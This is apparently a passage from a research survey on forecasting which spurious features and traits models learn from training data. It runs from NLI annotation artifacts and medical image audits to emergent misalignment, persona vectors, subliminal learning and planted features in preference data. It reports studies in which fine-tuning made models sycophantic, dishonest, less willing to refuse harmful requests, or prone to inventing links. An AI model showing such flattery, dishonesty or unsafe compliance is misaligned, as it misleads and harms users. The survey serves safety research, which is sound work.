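The strengths are least useful when two features are almost equally strong. For such pairs, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that used neither feature and gave almost every text the same answer. Retraining on the same data with a different seed sometimes changed which feature the classifier used. A forecaster should therefore give separate probabilities that the classifier will use the first feature, that it will use the second, and that training will fail.

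Collapsed runs may also make some pairs look closer than they are, because a classifier that always answers "X" with the same confidence has a margin of zero, just like one that gives both features equal weight. Reports should therefore give the result for each of the two cells as well as the average. Across the study, the two cells usually agreed fairly well, with a median gap of 1.3 nats, but the researchers found no way to predict which cell would show the stronger preference.

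Reversing the correlation can also change which feature wins. The model learned mood when the training passages were either confident and happy or hedged and sad, but it learned confidence when they were either confident and sad or hedged and happy. The winner also changed for sycophancy against hedging, sycophancy against remarks in parentheses, and argumentative structure against a planted string. Giving each feature a fixed strength can't predict these reversals, because it predicts the same margin for both correlations. If the margin is +4 with one correlation and −4 with the other, the best single prediction is a tie, which is wrong in both cases.

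The derivation for probes implies that the direction of the correlation should not matter, because reversing it replaces d_B with −d_B, which has the same length. This matches the experiments, where the reversals occurred almost only in fine-tuning. They were more common when the two features had similar directions in the activations, but some such pairs showed no reversal, and the researchers found no rule that separated the cases. Until someone finds one, a forecaster has to test the combination of values that occurs in the training data.

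A ranking from pairs may not hold when more features compete. The researchers extended the test from two features to six, in a task with more than two classes. The rankings from probes and fine-tuned models then matched less closely, by an amount that depended on the layer probed. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, by contrast, the order of the image cues stayed the same whether three or four of them predicted the label. A real dataset may contain dozens of predictive features, and they will rarely match the label equally often. Every main contest in the Redwood study used two features that matched the label perfectly, so the strengths do not measure how much predictivity a strong feature can lose before the model learns a weaker one instead.

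## Could the shortcuts found in real datasets have been foreseen?

The Redwood researchers chose their 37 features first and then built datasets around them. A developer with an existing dataset, where any spurious features arose by accident, has no such list and must find the candidates as well as rank them. Several audits can help before the main training run because they need only the data and perhaps a small auxiliary classifier.

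### Training on part of the input

To check for spurious features without naming any, a developer can hide a part of the input that the task requires. In natural language inference, each example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise contradicts it, and "neutral" otherwise. A classifier given only the hypothesis should do little better than guessing.

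Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled 67.0% of test examples in SNLI, a large inference dataset, and 53.9% in MNLI, while always choosing the most common label gets 34.3% and 35.4%. Crowd workers had written the hypotheses, and many used the same tricks, such as adding "not" to produce a contradiction. The instructions may also have influenced them, since the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors" and both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment in SNLI.

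Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets. On the six datasets in this table, their network did better than always guessing the most common label.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written by crowd workers | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI (validation set) | Written by crowd workers | 55.5% | 35.5% |
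| SPR | Generated from another dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Adapted from science questions | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Generated automatically | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | Generated from another dataset | 61.1% | 57.5% |

On SPR, the network beat the best published result for models that read both sentences (80.6%). On the other four datasets, it did no better than always guessing the most common label.

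A low hypothesis-only score doesn't mean that a dataset is free of spurious features. Word overlap, for example, is a relation between the premise and the hypothesis, so a classifier that reads only the hypothesis can't detect it. A hypothesis-only score close to the full model's is also ambiguous. In the second round of *Adversarial NLI* (2019), whose examples people wrote to fool trained models, the full model had 43.3% accuracy and the hypothesis-only model had 42.6%. The researchers attributed the small gap to the test being very hard. The full model did well on MNLI after training on the same data.

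Gururangan and colleagues tested whether three models that read both sentences relied on clues to the label in the hypothesis. They called a test example "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" if it got it wrong. On SNLI, the three models had 92–93% accuracy on easy examples and 69–73% on hard ones.

The hard examples work as a rough conflict test because the hypothesis-only classifier gets them all wrong, so a full model that gives the same answer is also wrong. The three models were wrong on 27–31% of the hard SNLI examples and 36–44% of the hard MNLI examples, so they gave the same answer as the classifier at most that often. The models performed worse without the help of these clues, but they didn't rely on the hypothesis alone.

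In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) hid much more of the input, deleting everything except stop words (such as "and", "of" and "the") and shuffling what was left. A BERT model trained on the remaining words predicted the label with 58% to 77% accuracy across six tasks, each with two balanced classes.

They then trained models on complete film reviews and tested them on tweets. The predictions of a transformer trained from random weights still tracked the stop words that had accompanied praise in the reviews. Pretrained BERT's predictions tracked them only mildly. An audit of the reviews would have given the same result for both models, so it could not have forecast this difference.

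### Counting features and labels

Partial-input tests reveal that something predicts the label, but the developer still has to work out what it is. The most direct way is to count how often each word occurs with each label. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

The score is positive when a word and a label occur together more often than they would by chance. Rare words can get extreme scores from only a few examples, so the researchers added 100 to every count before computing the scores.

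Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced this ranking with a statistical test. They argue that in a language-understanding task, no single word should reveal the label, because its meaning depends on the context. Even "amazing" can appear in a negative review. They call such a task a competency problem and test every word against the null hypothesis that it is uninformative:

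z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is how often the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word is uninformative (1/3 for SNLI). Suppose two words each have 40% of their occurrences in contradictions, but one occurs 900 times and the other 9,000 times. Their z values are 4.2 and 13.4. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI with a strict correction for multiple tests, which puts the threshold near 5. Only the more frequent word would exceed it, although both have the same PMI without smoothing.

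They also model how such correlations arise. Suppose there are two labels, and writers discard a fraction r of the examples that pair a certain word with one of them. The other label's share among examples with that word is then

1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.2, the share is 56% instead of 50%. Collecting more examples from the same writers doesn't reduce this bias but makes it easier to detect.

For a forecaster, the z-score is better as a filter than as a ranking, because common words with only a slight imbalance can score highest. In SNLI, the highest-scoring words for the neutral label were "for" and "to". The number of flagged words varies between datasets. *CKBP v2* (2023), which presents a dataset of commonsense statements, used the test as a quality check and flagged 83 of 3,852 words.

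To test whether models use such words, Gardner and colleagues took the 50 words with the highest z-scores for each label and the 50 with the lowest, and gave each word alone to a trained model. In a model trained on SNLI, the high-scoring words raised the probability of their label more than the low-scoring words did, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points.

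These are averages over groups of 50, so they don't show how many of the flagged words affected the model. A single word is also a strange input, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, and the model may treat the same word differently in a sentence.

### Utility and detectability

Counting measures predictivity but not availability. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) measured both for medical images. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT. G-AUDIT gives two scores to each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of an image.

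Utility is the information that the attribute A gives about the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose two hospitals each supply half the images, and 90% of one hospital's patients are ill but 10% of the other's. Knowing the hospital reduces the uncertainty about the diagnosis from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the utility is 0.53. The published scores are also adjusted for chance and for the number of categories.

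To measure detectability, the researchers train a network to predict the attribute from the image. They rotate the training data so that every image gets a prediction Â from a network that did not train on it. The score is the information that the predictions give about the true attribute among images with the same label:

detectability = I(A; Â | Y)

Comparing images with the same label matters because a network might otherwise infer the hospital from the disease. Pavlak and colleagues demonstrated this with an invented attribute that correlated with cancer but had no effect on the images. A network still predicted the attribute much better than chance, but its detectability score was not significantly different from zero.

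Drenkow and colleagues audited ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 images of skin lesions, for the task of separating malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

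Year, height and width have the highest utility and detectability, so they are the main candidates for shortcuts. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, but the network could still detect the original size, probably because the original size indicates the camera or clinic.

To estimate how much damage an attribute with a utility score of only 0.05 could do, the researchers planted a clearly visible mark with the same utility in the training images, then reversed its relation to the diagnosis in the test images. The classifier's AUROC fell by about 0.2. This drop is an approximate upper limit on the harm, and it doesn't show that a classifier trained on the original images relied on the year or the image size.

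Drenkow and colleagues also found that they could read the year and image height from a trained classifier's activations. But they could read the patient's sex fairly well too, although sex is almost unrelated to the diagnosis. As the experiments on probes showed, a model may not use all the information that can be read from its activations.

The best evidence that the two scores predict reliance comes from planted features. Pavlak and colleagues added artifacts such as noise and image compression to HAM10000, another set of skin images, and measured how far AUROC fell when the correlation reversed. Utility predicted the size of the fall. Among artifacts with the same utility, detectability also predicted it, with a Kendall correlation of 0.72 to 0.80 depending on the utility. Without ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.8 means 90% of pairs are in the right order.

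They then ranked the attributes that HAM10000 already had. Among those without medical relevance, the source of the image was the most concerning, followed by skin type, the presence of a ruler, and ink markings on the skin. This ranking is close to a forecast for an unmodified dataset, but they did not report a conflict test to score it.

### How many flagged correlations does a model use?

*UNMASK* connects audits of the data to tests of the trained classifier. A language model looks at unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that can check any text for the pattern. For MNLI it proposed 625 patterns, of which 172 remained after the researchers' system removed duplicates and faulty code. The system then tested whether each pattern predicted a label, repeated the test on separate data, and kept the ten patterns with the best combination of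 three scores:

- the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent
- coverage, the share of examples with that label that contain the pattern
- precision, the share of examples with the pattern that have that label

*UNMASK* tests whether a classifier relies on a pattern by having a language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. It counts the pattern as used if the rewrites reliably lower the classifier's probability for the associated label.

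| Dataset | Classifier | Patterns tested | Patterns used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | BERT | 10 | 9 |
| MNLI | RoBERTa | 10 | 6 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | BERT | 10 | 10 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | RoBERTa | 10 | 10 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | BERT | 8 | 0 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | BERT | 5 | 0 |

These proportions apply only to the top-scoring patterns, so they don't mean that models use most of the correlations an audit flags. The figures for CivilComments may also be slightly high, because the rewriting removed several patterns at once. When it removed one at a time, BERT used nine of the ten.

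The odds ratio alone was a poor guide to which patterns the classifiers used. The highest in MNLI was 10.01, for pairs with a word like "every" in the premise and one like "never" in the hypothesis. The test did not show that either classifier used this pattern. It may have had too few examples, because the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions and the reported average fall in probability was still 7.4 points. Word overlap had an odds ratio of only 3.1 to 3.5, but removing it had the largest effects, at 11 to 15 points.

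Across the ten MNLI patterns, the size of the effect has a rank correlation of 0.72 with coverage and −0.30 with the odds ratio. This makes sense because a pattern that occurs in few examples can do little to reduce the training loss. The linear networks discussed earlier also gave more weight to larger clusters of examples. But three of the ten patterns are versions of word overlap, and the selection favoured patterns that were strong on at least one score, so the correlations are only weak evidence that forecasters should give more weight to coverage.

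In the film reviews, words such as "superb" and "terrible" had an average odds ratio of about 5, higher than that of word overlap, yet BERT used none of the patterns based on them. BERT did not depend on those particular words, but it may still have relied on sentiment words in general, because a rewritten review has to express the same opinion and so probably contains other words of praise or criticism. Gardner and colleagues would call all these correlations spurious, while *UNMASK* treats the words as expressions of the target feature. Counting can't settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on what the developer wants the classifier to do.

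### Three shortcuts in hindsight

**Word overlap in MNLI.** In March 2018, Gururangan and colleagues reported that the premise contained every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of SNLI's entailments, but in 0.2% of its other examples. With balanced labels, such a hypothesis is an entailment about 96% of the time. They noted similar trends in MNLI. BERT came out later that year, and in 2019 McCoy and colleagues published HANS, the conflict test that showed how much BERT relied on shared words.

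In hindsight, the count was enough to make word overlap a candidate before anyone trained BERT on MNLI. Gururangan and colleagues also expected supervised models to exploit whatever shortcuts a dataset contained. But they did not rank word overlap against other features or predict how much a particular model would rely on it. The count alone could not have predicted that reliance, because it is the same for every model trained on the same data. In *UNMASK*'s experiments, ordinary training on MNLI gave BERT about 52% accuracy on HANS and RoBERTa about 74%. In hindsight, an indicator that takes the model into account, such as description length, might have distinguished the two.

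**Hospital and equipment marks in chest X-rays.** By 2021, researchers had reported that chest X-ray classifiers relied on marks such as the text hospitals print on the images. Others had found the same problem with chest drains in patients with a collapsed lung. Drenkow and colleagues write that researchers discovered these cases by inspecting images manually, and that G-AUDIT would have found them before training.

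That claim is made in hindsight, and Drenkow and colleagues did not test it on the X-rays. The claim is plausible for the hospital, since datasets often record where an image came from and a small network could measure how visible the source is in the image. It is less plausible for chest drains, because G-AUDIT can score only recorded attributes. Somebody would first have had to suspect the drains and label the images that show them.

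**Response length in reward models.** Singhal and colleagues documented in 2023 that reward models tend to score longer answers higher. In hindsight, this was the easiest of the three shortcuts to check. Each training example is a pair of answers with one marked as preferred, so a developer only has to count how often the preferred answer is longer. If it is longer in 5,500 of 10,000 pairs, Gardner and colleagues' formula gives z = 10.

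Such a count would have shown that length was predictive, but a longer answer may also be better. Earlier evidence on how readily models use length was mixed. Most of Warstadt and colleagues' models relied more on a linguistic feature than on sentence length, while the base version of GPT-3 followed length about half the time when length competed with implication. A forecaster who went by the first result might have ranked length too low.

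*UNMASK* has since searched for patterns in RewardBench2, a set of human preferences for testing reward models. Length predicted the preference in some parts of the set, but in one of them people rejected longer answers. The direction of a length preference may therefore depend on the developer's choice of data. The search came years after researchers had discovered the shortcut, and it did not test a reward model.

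None of the audits described here both recorded a ranking before training on an unmodified dataset and scored that ranking afterwards with a conflict test. Pavlak and colleagues' ranking for HAM10000 comes closest. A developer could complete the experiment by training a classifier and testing it on images where the source and the diagnosis conflict.

### Finding candidates that nobody listed

*UNMASK* shows how much the list of candidates depends on the search method. In CivilComments, words that name a group of people, such as "Muslim" or "black", can make a classifier more likely to call a comment toxic. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults and included none of the eight groups that the dataset's creators had labelled. *UNMASK*'s ten patterns covered six of the eight without access to those labels, but missed "male" and "female". They also included some unlabelled patterns,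 such as frequent use of the word "you".

*UNMASK* can find only patterns that a short piece of code can check. This excludes most differences in topic, style or meaning, which were among the features in the Redwood tournament. In one part of RewardBench2, none of 95 proposed patterns passed the statistical tests. The researchers point out that this part may contain no surface cues, or may contain cues that the code can't express.

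For image data, a forecaster can look for candidate spurious features inside an already trained network. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, examined a ResNet-50 trained to resist small changes to its input, which makes its internal features easier for people to interpret. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they selected the five units in the last hidden layer that contributed most to predicting the class. Five crowd workers then looked at the images that activated each unit most strongly, with the relevant area highlighted, and judged whether that area showed the object itself, another object or the background.

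The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 units to be spurious, and 93 of the classes had at least one. These proportions may not hold for all of ImageNet, because Singla and Feizi chose classes on which models were either very accurate or very inaccurate.

They then tested four ordinary networks by adding noise to the highlighted areas. Noise in spurious areas reduced accuracy about as much as noise in the object itself. For drakes (male ducks), noise in any of the spurious areas reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40 points, compared with less than 5 for any area that showed the bird.

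This resembles a pilot run, since the candidates came from one network and the test used others. The method can't show what networks will learn from a new dataset until someone has trained one on it, and it misses features that have no specific location in the image, such as a person's gender. Researchers have begun to use interpretability tools in a similar way for preference data.

A developer could also use a partial-input test to check whether a list is complete. Suppose a classifier that reads only the hypotheses is 67% accurate, but one that receives only their listed features is 50% accurate. The gap means that the hypotheses contain other clues, which the developer could look for in the examples that only the first classifier gets right.

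## Can we forecast what a language model will absorb from fine-tuning data?

The audits in the previous section look for features that predict a label, but conversations used to fine-tune a language model may have no label. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on harmful data in one narrow domain can make it misbehave on questions unrelated to that data, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In such cases, the spurious feature may be a trait, such as flattery or overconfidence, that appears throughout the training answers although the developer never meant to teach it.

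Several recent methods try to detect the traits a model would pick up from fine-tuning data by running the data through the model before training. The activations show how far the data lies along the model's internal directions. If the training answers lie further along the direction for flattery than the model's own answers do, fine-tuning will probably make the model more flattering. These methods require access to the activations but no weight updates.

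### Measuring a trait in the training data

*Persona Vectors* (2025) applied this idea to character traits. A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to one trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to find it. For sycophancy, researchers write instructions that tell the model to agree with the user whatever the user says, and opposite instructions that tell it not to. The model answers the same questions under both, and a second model scores each answer for the trait and for coherence. The researchers keep only the coherent answers that follow the instructions, average the activations over each set of answers at one layer, and subtract:

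v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Here h̄⁺ is the average activation with the trait and h̄⁻ the average without it. Their difference is like the one in the Redwood tournament, but it comes from the model's own writing.

To make a forecast, *Persona Vectors* compares each training answer y with the answer y′ that the starting model gives to the same question x:

projection difference = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, y′ᵢ)] · v/‖v‖

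Suppose activations have two dimensions and v/‖v‖ is (0.6, 0.8). If the training answers average (3, 2) and the model's own answers average (1, 1), the difference is (2, 1) and the projection difference is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. If the model's own answers instead average (3, 1.75), the same training data gives a projection difference of only 0.2, because the model already answers that way and there is little for it to learn from the data.

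*Persona Vectors* reports that this measure correlates strongly with how much of the trait models show after fine-tuning. It also reports a strong correlation between how far a model moves along the vector during fine-tuning and how much of the trait it then shows. The second correlation is useful for monitoring but not for forecasting, since measuring the movement requires the fine-tuned model.

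The method works only if the direction exists before fine-tuning and keeps its meaning afterwards. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public pretraining checkpoints. Usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and adding these early vectors to the activations of the finished chat model still made it show more of the trait. But the vector for humour had hardly any effect until the end of pretraining, and different ways of eliciting a trait produced vectors that captured different aspects of it. A projection may therefore be low because the vector is poor rather than because the data is safe. The researchers tested whether the vectors can steer a model, but not whether they can forecast the result of fine-tuning.

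### An outside test with false answers

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested persona vectors on data that contained false statements but nothing harmful. They collected wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sport, and sorted the answers in each domain into five datasets, from slightly wrong to nonsensical. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each dataset and asked it unrelated questions. The share of misaligned answers was 4% after training on the mildest arithmetic errors and more than 60% after training on the worst.

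The persona vectors did well in this part of the test. Before training, the researchers projected each dataset onto eight vectors. In every domain, the projections onto the dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism vectors rose as the data became more wrong, and fine-tuning then moved the model furthest along the same three vectors.

A simpler indicator also predicted misalignment. The researchers measured how much probability the starting model gave to answers as wrong as those in each dataset, relative to the correct answer. The lower this relative probability, the more misaligned the model became after fine-tuning on that dataset. In every domain, the correlation was stronger than 0.8 on one set of test questions and stronger than 0.7 on another, though each domain had only a handful of datasets.

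Both indicators could be measuring only how false the data is. To separate falsehood from misalignment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 facts the model firmly believed and created two datasets that taught the same false version of each. For the first, they told the model that wrote the answers to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the fact was true, along with its consequences. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning.

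The first kind of dataset caused more misalignment than the second for 11 of the 12 facts. Yet the two kinds had similar projections on all eight persona vectors, and both scored higher than matching datasets with true facts. The projections distinguished false facts from true ones but didn't show which kind of false dataset would cause more misalignment. This comparison works like a conflict test for the projections, because falsehood and misalignment rise together in most of the data, but here misalignment differed between two kinds of dataset that were both false.

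Text-based filters did no better. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o at most 1.2%. They flagged 76% to 99% of each dataset with openly harmful medical or financial advice.

The test differs from the original method in that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues subtracted the projection of the matching true dataset, whereas *Persona Vectors* subtracts that of the model's own answers. They did find that how strongly the model still believed the true fact after fine-tuning closely tracked the damage. For the first kind of dataset, this measure had a correlation with misalignment of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on the other. But a developer can measure it only after training.

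### Reading a preference dataset without a list

Researchers can build a persona vector only for a trait they have already thought of. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, instead started from the features that the model already represents. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any token. They grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters, and a language model described what each cluster seemed to represent.

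The data was Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and DPO trains the model to favour the chosen response. For each pair i and each cluster R, the researchers compute

uᵢ = (1/|R|) Σ_g ( [c_g > 0.01] − [r_g > 0.01] )

where c_g is the share of tokens in the chosen response on which feature g is active, and r_g is the share in the rejected response. A bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. If a cluster has four features and three of them pass the threshold in the chosen response but only one does in the rejected response, u is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

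The researchers then sort the pairs into 512 groups by what the responses are about, without regard to which response won. For each group and cluster they compute

Δ = average u inside the group − average u outside it

A large positive Δ means that this part of the dataset rewards the concept more than the rest does. The researchers have to sort the data without using which response won, because otherwise the groups would already reflect the preference that Δ is meant to measure. Subtracting the outside average removes differences that run through the whole dataset. For instance, chosen responses may be longer, which makes many features more likely to pass the threshold. But the subtraction also means Δ can't reveal a preference that is equally strong everywhere. As a final check, the researchers keep only results with the same sign in both halves of the data.

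A second version of the method starts by selecting the prompts that most strongly express a concept, such as a request for emotional support. It then tests whether the chosen and rejected responses to those prompts differ in a way that they don't for other prompts.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) also uses sparse autoencoders to produce readable descriptions of preference data. A forecaster could use either method to list candidate features to rank. Bhalla and colleagues went further by training a model on the data and comparing the result with their predictions.

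### What the figure of 0.9 measures

The researchers work at Goodfire, which is building the method into Silico, a commercial platform for designing models. In *Predictive Data Debugging*, which presents the research to customers, Goodfire says its predictions reach "R² = 0.9 against what the model actually learns".

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary examples, then trained it further on Dolci with DPO. They gave the model prompts from Dolci before and after DPO, and ran both sets of answers through the sparse autoencoder. For each cluster, they compared the observed change in the answers with the change predicted from the chosen and rejected responses. The R² was 0.9 for the first version of the method and 0.58 for the version that begins with prompts.

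The figure describes how well predicted changes match observed ones across clusters, for one model and one dataset, on the kind of prompts that the model trained on. It doesn't mean that the method predicts nine in ten of the behaviours a model learns. The sparse autoencoder provides both the prediction and the measurement, so any concept it doesn't represent is missing from both and can't lower the score.

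The lower figure matters more to a developer worried about surprises. Many of the prompt clusters each make up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, and a person browsing the dataset would probably miss them.

The score also measures something closer to predictivity than to availability. If Spanish and code always appeared together in the chosen responses, both would get high scores, which would give little indication of which one the model would follow. In real preference data, some features accompany the chosen response more often than others, and counting this may be enough to produce a high R². A useful baseline would count simple text properties in the chosen and rejected responses and measure how much of the change these counts predict.

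No outside group appears to have checked the figure yet.

### Planted goblins, invented links and physics

Goodfire describes a test with a planted feature as validation of the method. Bhalla and colleagues altered about 5% of the examples at both stages of training so that the preferred answers included the word "goblin". The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions. Several changes to the DPO training, such as penalizing responses for the feature, greatly reduced these mentions.

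Goodfire says its pipeline both identified the problem and fixed it. But in the experiment the paper describes, the researchers already knew which feature they had planted, and they found its direction using separate examples with and without goblins. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can suppress a known feature. To test discovery, someone else would have to plant the feature without telling the forecaster what it is.

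The findings that the researchers did not plant are better evidence of discovery. The first version of the method showed that some of Dolci's chosen responses comply with unsafe requests that the rejected responses refuse. After DPO, the model refused fewer harmful requests on standard safety tests. The other version showed that the dataset rewarded links in answers about sensitive topics. After DPO, the model produced more of these links, and the researchers checked them by hand and found that almost all were invented.

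It also found that the chosen responses flattered users who asked speculative or nonsensical questions about physics. The trained model learned to do this, but its scores on general tests of sycophancy hardly changed. A developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the data was harmless. Forecasters therefore need to predict where a trait will appear as well as how strong it will be. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also observes that models fine-tuned on narrow harmful data give misaligned answers to some evaluation questions more than to others.

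Removing the responsible examples did not always prevent the behaviour. The dataset also rewarded an unwelcome kind of fan fiction, and when Bhalla and colleagues removed the matching pairs, DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They then found a much larger cluster of such stories in the data from the earlier fine-tuning stage. Their explanation is that DPO amplifies what a model has already learned, so other pairs that reward fiction can strengthen this kind too. Qin and colleagues found a similar indirect influence in their sentence-structure experiments.

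### Adding the data to the model's activations

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to imitate the effect of training without naming any direction. They run each training example through the starting model, take the activations at its last token and average them:

h_data = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ

They then ask the model test questions and add this average to its activations a at every layer:

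ã = a + α · h_data

α sets the strength of the alteration. If the altered model names the panda as its favourite animal more often than the unaltered one, the forecast is that training on the data will have the same effect.

They tested this on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that seems unrelated to it. They used four datasets, each known to shift a preference even after people and language models had removed any examples that seemed related to it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target.

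| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for the panda and the UK were close. For Reagan the direction was right but the size was far off, and for New York the direction was wrong. The predicted rises were all between 7 and 13 percentage points, while the real changes ranged from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 89. The forecasts missed by 40.5 points on average, compared with 46.0 for predicting no change.

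The predicted changes are in the same order as the real ones, with Reagan first and New York last. But the predicted rises for Reagan and the panda differ by only 0.2 points, and those for the UK and New York by 0.4, so the match could easily be luck. Fine-tuning on ordinary control data reduced the rate for New York to 0.8%, so most of its fall had little to do with the hidden preference.

The method still detected something that a keyword search and GPT-4o missed in the data. Neither the search nor GPT-4o, which judged the meaning of the examples, found any of the four preferences.

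A second test measured how often the model gave unsafe answers after training on datasets with no openly harmful text.

| Dataset | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, some about safety | 40.75% | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Instructions, none about safety | 40.75% | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 40.75% | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 40.75% | 44.85% | 45.40% |

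The forecast correctly predicted a rise for all four datasets, but its ranking of them was worse than chance, with a Spearman correlation of −0.6. It ordered the two instruction datasets correctly, and also the two code datasets, but it ranked both instruction datasets above both code datasets when the reverse was true. Four datasets give only weak evidence that the method ranks badly, but the result doesn't support using it to compare different kinds of data.

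These forecasts weren't blind either, because Wang and colleagues tried values of α between 0 and 8 and reported the best result. For the two instruction datasets, the paper lists the results at several values and reports the highest as its forecast. An α of 1 would have given 43.25% and 46.90%, both closer to what happened.

If the researchers chose the highest result for every dataset, the method could never have predicted a fall, because an α of 0 leaves the model unchanged, which gives the rate before training. That would explain the error for New York and make the four correct rises much weaker evidence for the method. For the instructions that included safety topics, subtracting the average from the activations also raised the unsafe rate, to 48.00%, so some of the predicted rise may come from disturbing the model rather than anything specific to the data.

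The method uses little enough computing time to be worth testing properly. It took about 10% to 27% of the computing time of a fine-tuning run, and as few as four of the 8,747 Reagan examples were enough to predict a rise. A forecaster could choose α on some datasets, fix it, and score the forecasts on others. The test should also include mixed data, because every example in these preference datasets came from a set built to shift the preference, and ordinary examples in a mixture would dilute the average.

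### Examples in the prompt and models that predict themselves

A forecaster can avoid using activations by putting some training examples in the prompt and seeing how the model answers new questions, but this works poorly for the effects that matter most here. Emergent misalignment appears after fine-tuning on harmful examples but not when the same kind of examples are in the prompt. One likely reason is that a model can treat examples in a prompt as relevant only to similar questions, while fine-tuning changes weights that it uses for every question. The feature rankings that Si and colleagues obtained from ambiguous prompts may, for the same reason, not carry over to fine-tuning.

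Researchers have tried training a model to predict the results of its own fine-tuning. They prepared slightly harmful advice in 100 areas, such as careers and personal finance, and set half aside for testing. They fine-tuned copies of the model on advice from one area at a time and recorded how each copy answered questions about other areas. Then they trained the original model to predict those answers. For example, they gave it a few pieces of the career advice and a question about finance, and trained it to produce the answer given by the copy fine-tuned on career advice. After training on 2,500 such combinations, the model should be able to use a few examples from a new dataset to predict how fine-tuning on that dataset would change its answers.

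A second model scored how harmful the predicted and real answers were. With Qwen3-4B, the predictions were more accurate than every baseline, including the same model without the extra training and the results of fine-tuning on other datasets. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, the method was less accurate than the baseline that used results from other datasets. The small model's answers depended on the question and hardly at all on the training dataset, so there was little difference between datasets to forecast.

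The researchers note that the advice task is easy, since a person who has seen a few cases of emergent misalignment could guess the rest. So they also tried preferences with no obvious connection, such as a dream job and a way of handling stress. The method did well on these with a 14-billion-parameter model, although some of the links were guessable too. For example, a model that learned to give "artist" as its dream job also tended to give creative activities as its way of handling stress.

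A forecaster would most like to predict generalizations like the one in this example. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to use old German names for places that are now in Poland, such as Danzig. When they asked it which country suffers most from aggression and which is the aggressor, its answers were Poland and Germany. The original model, with examples in its prompt, gave Ukraine and Russia. The version trained on unrelated topics to predict itself gave Belgium and Montenegro.

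It is still unknown whether the method can predict effects that surprise people. The researchers tried several ways of producing such effects in models of up to 14 billion parameters, including reproducing cases that others had reported in larger models, but none of these attempts succeeded.

### The same data with a different model or training run

Model size may explain why those effects did not appear. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models for emergent misalignment and found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Severity had a correlation of 0.67 with model size. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues produced a great deal of misalignment in a 27-billion-parameter model using different data. But a pilot run on a small model could still miss the effect.

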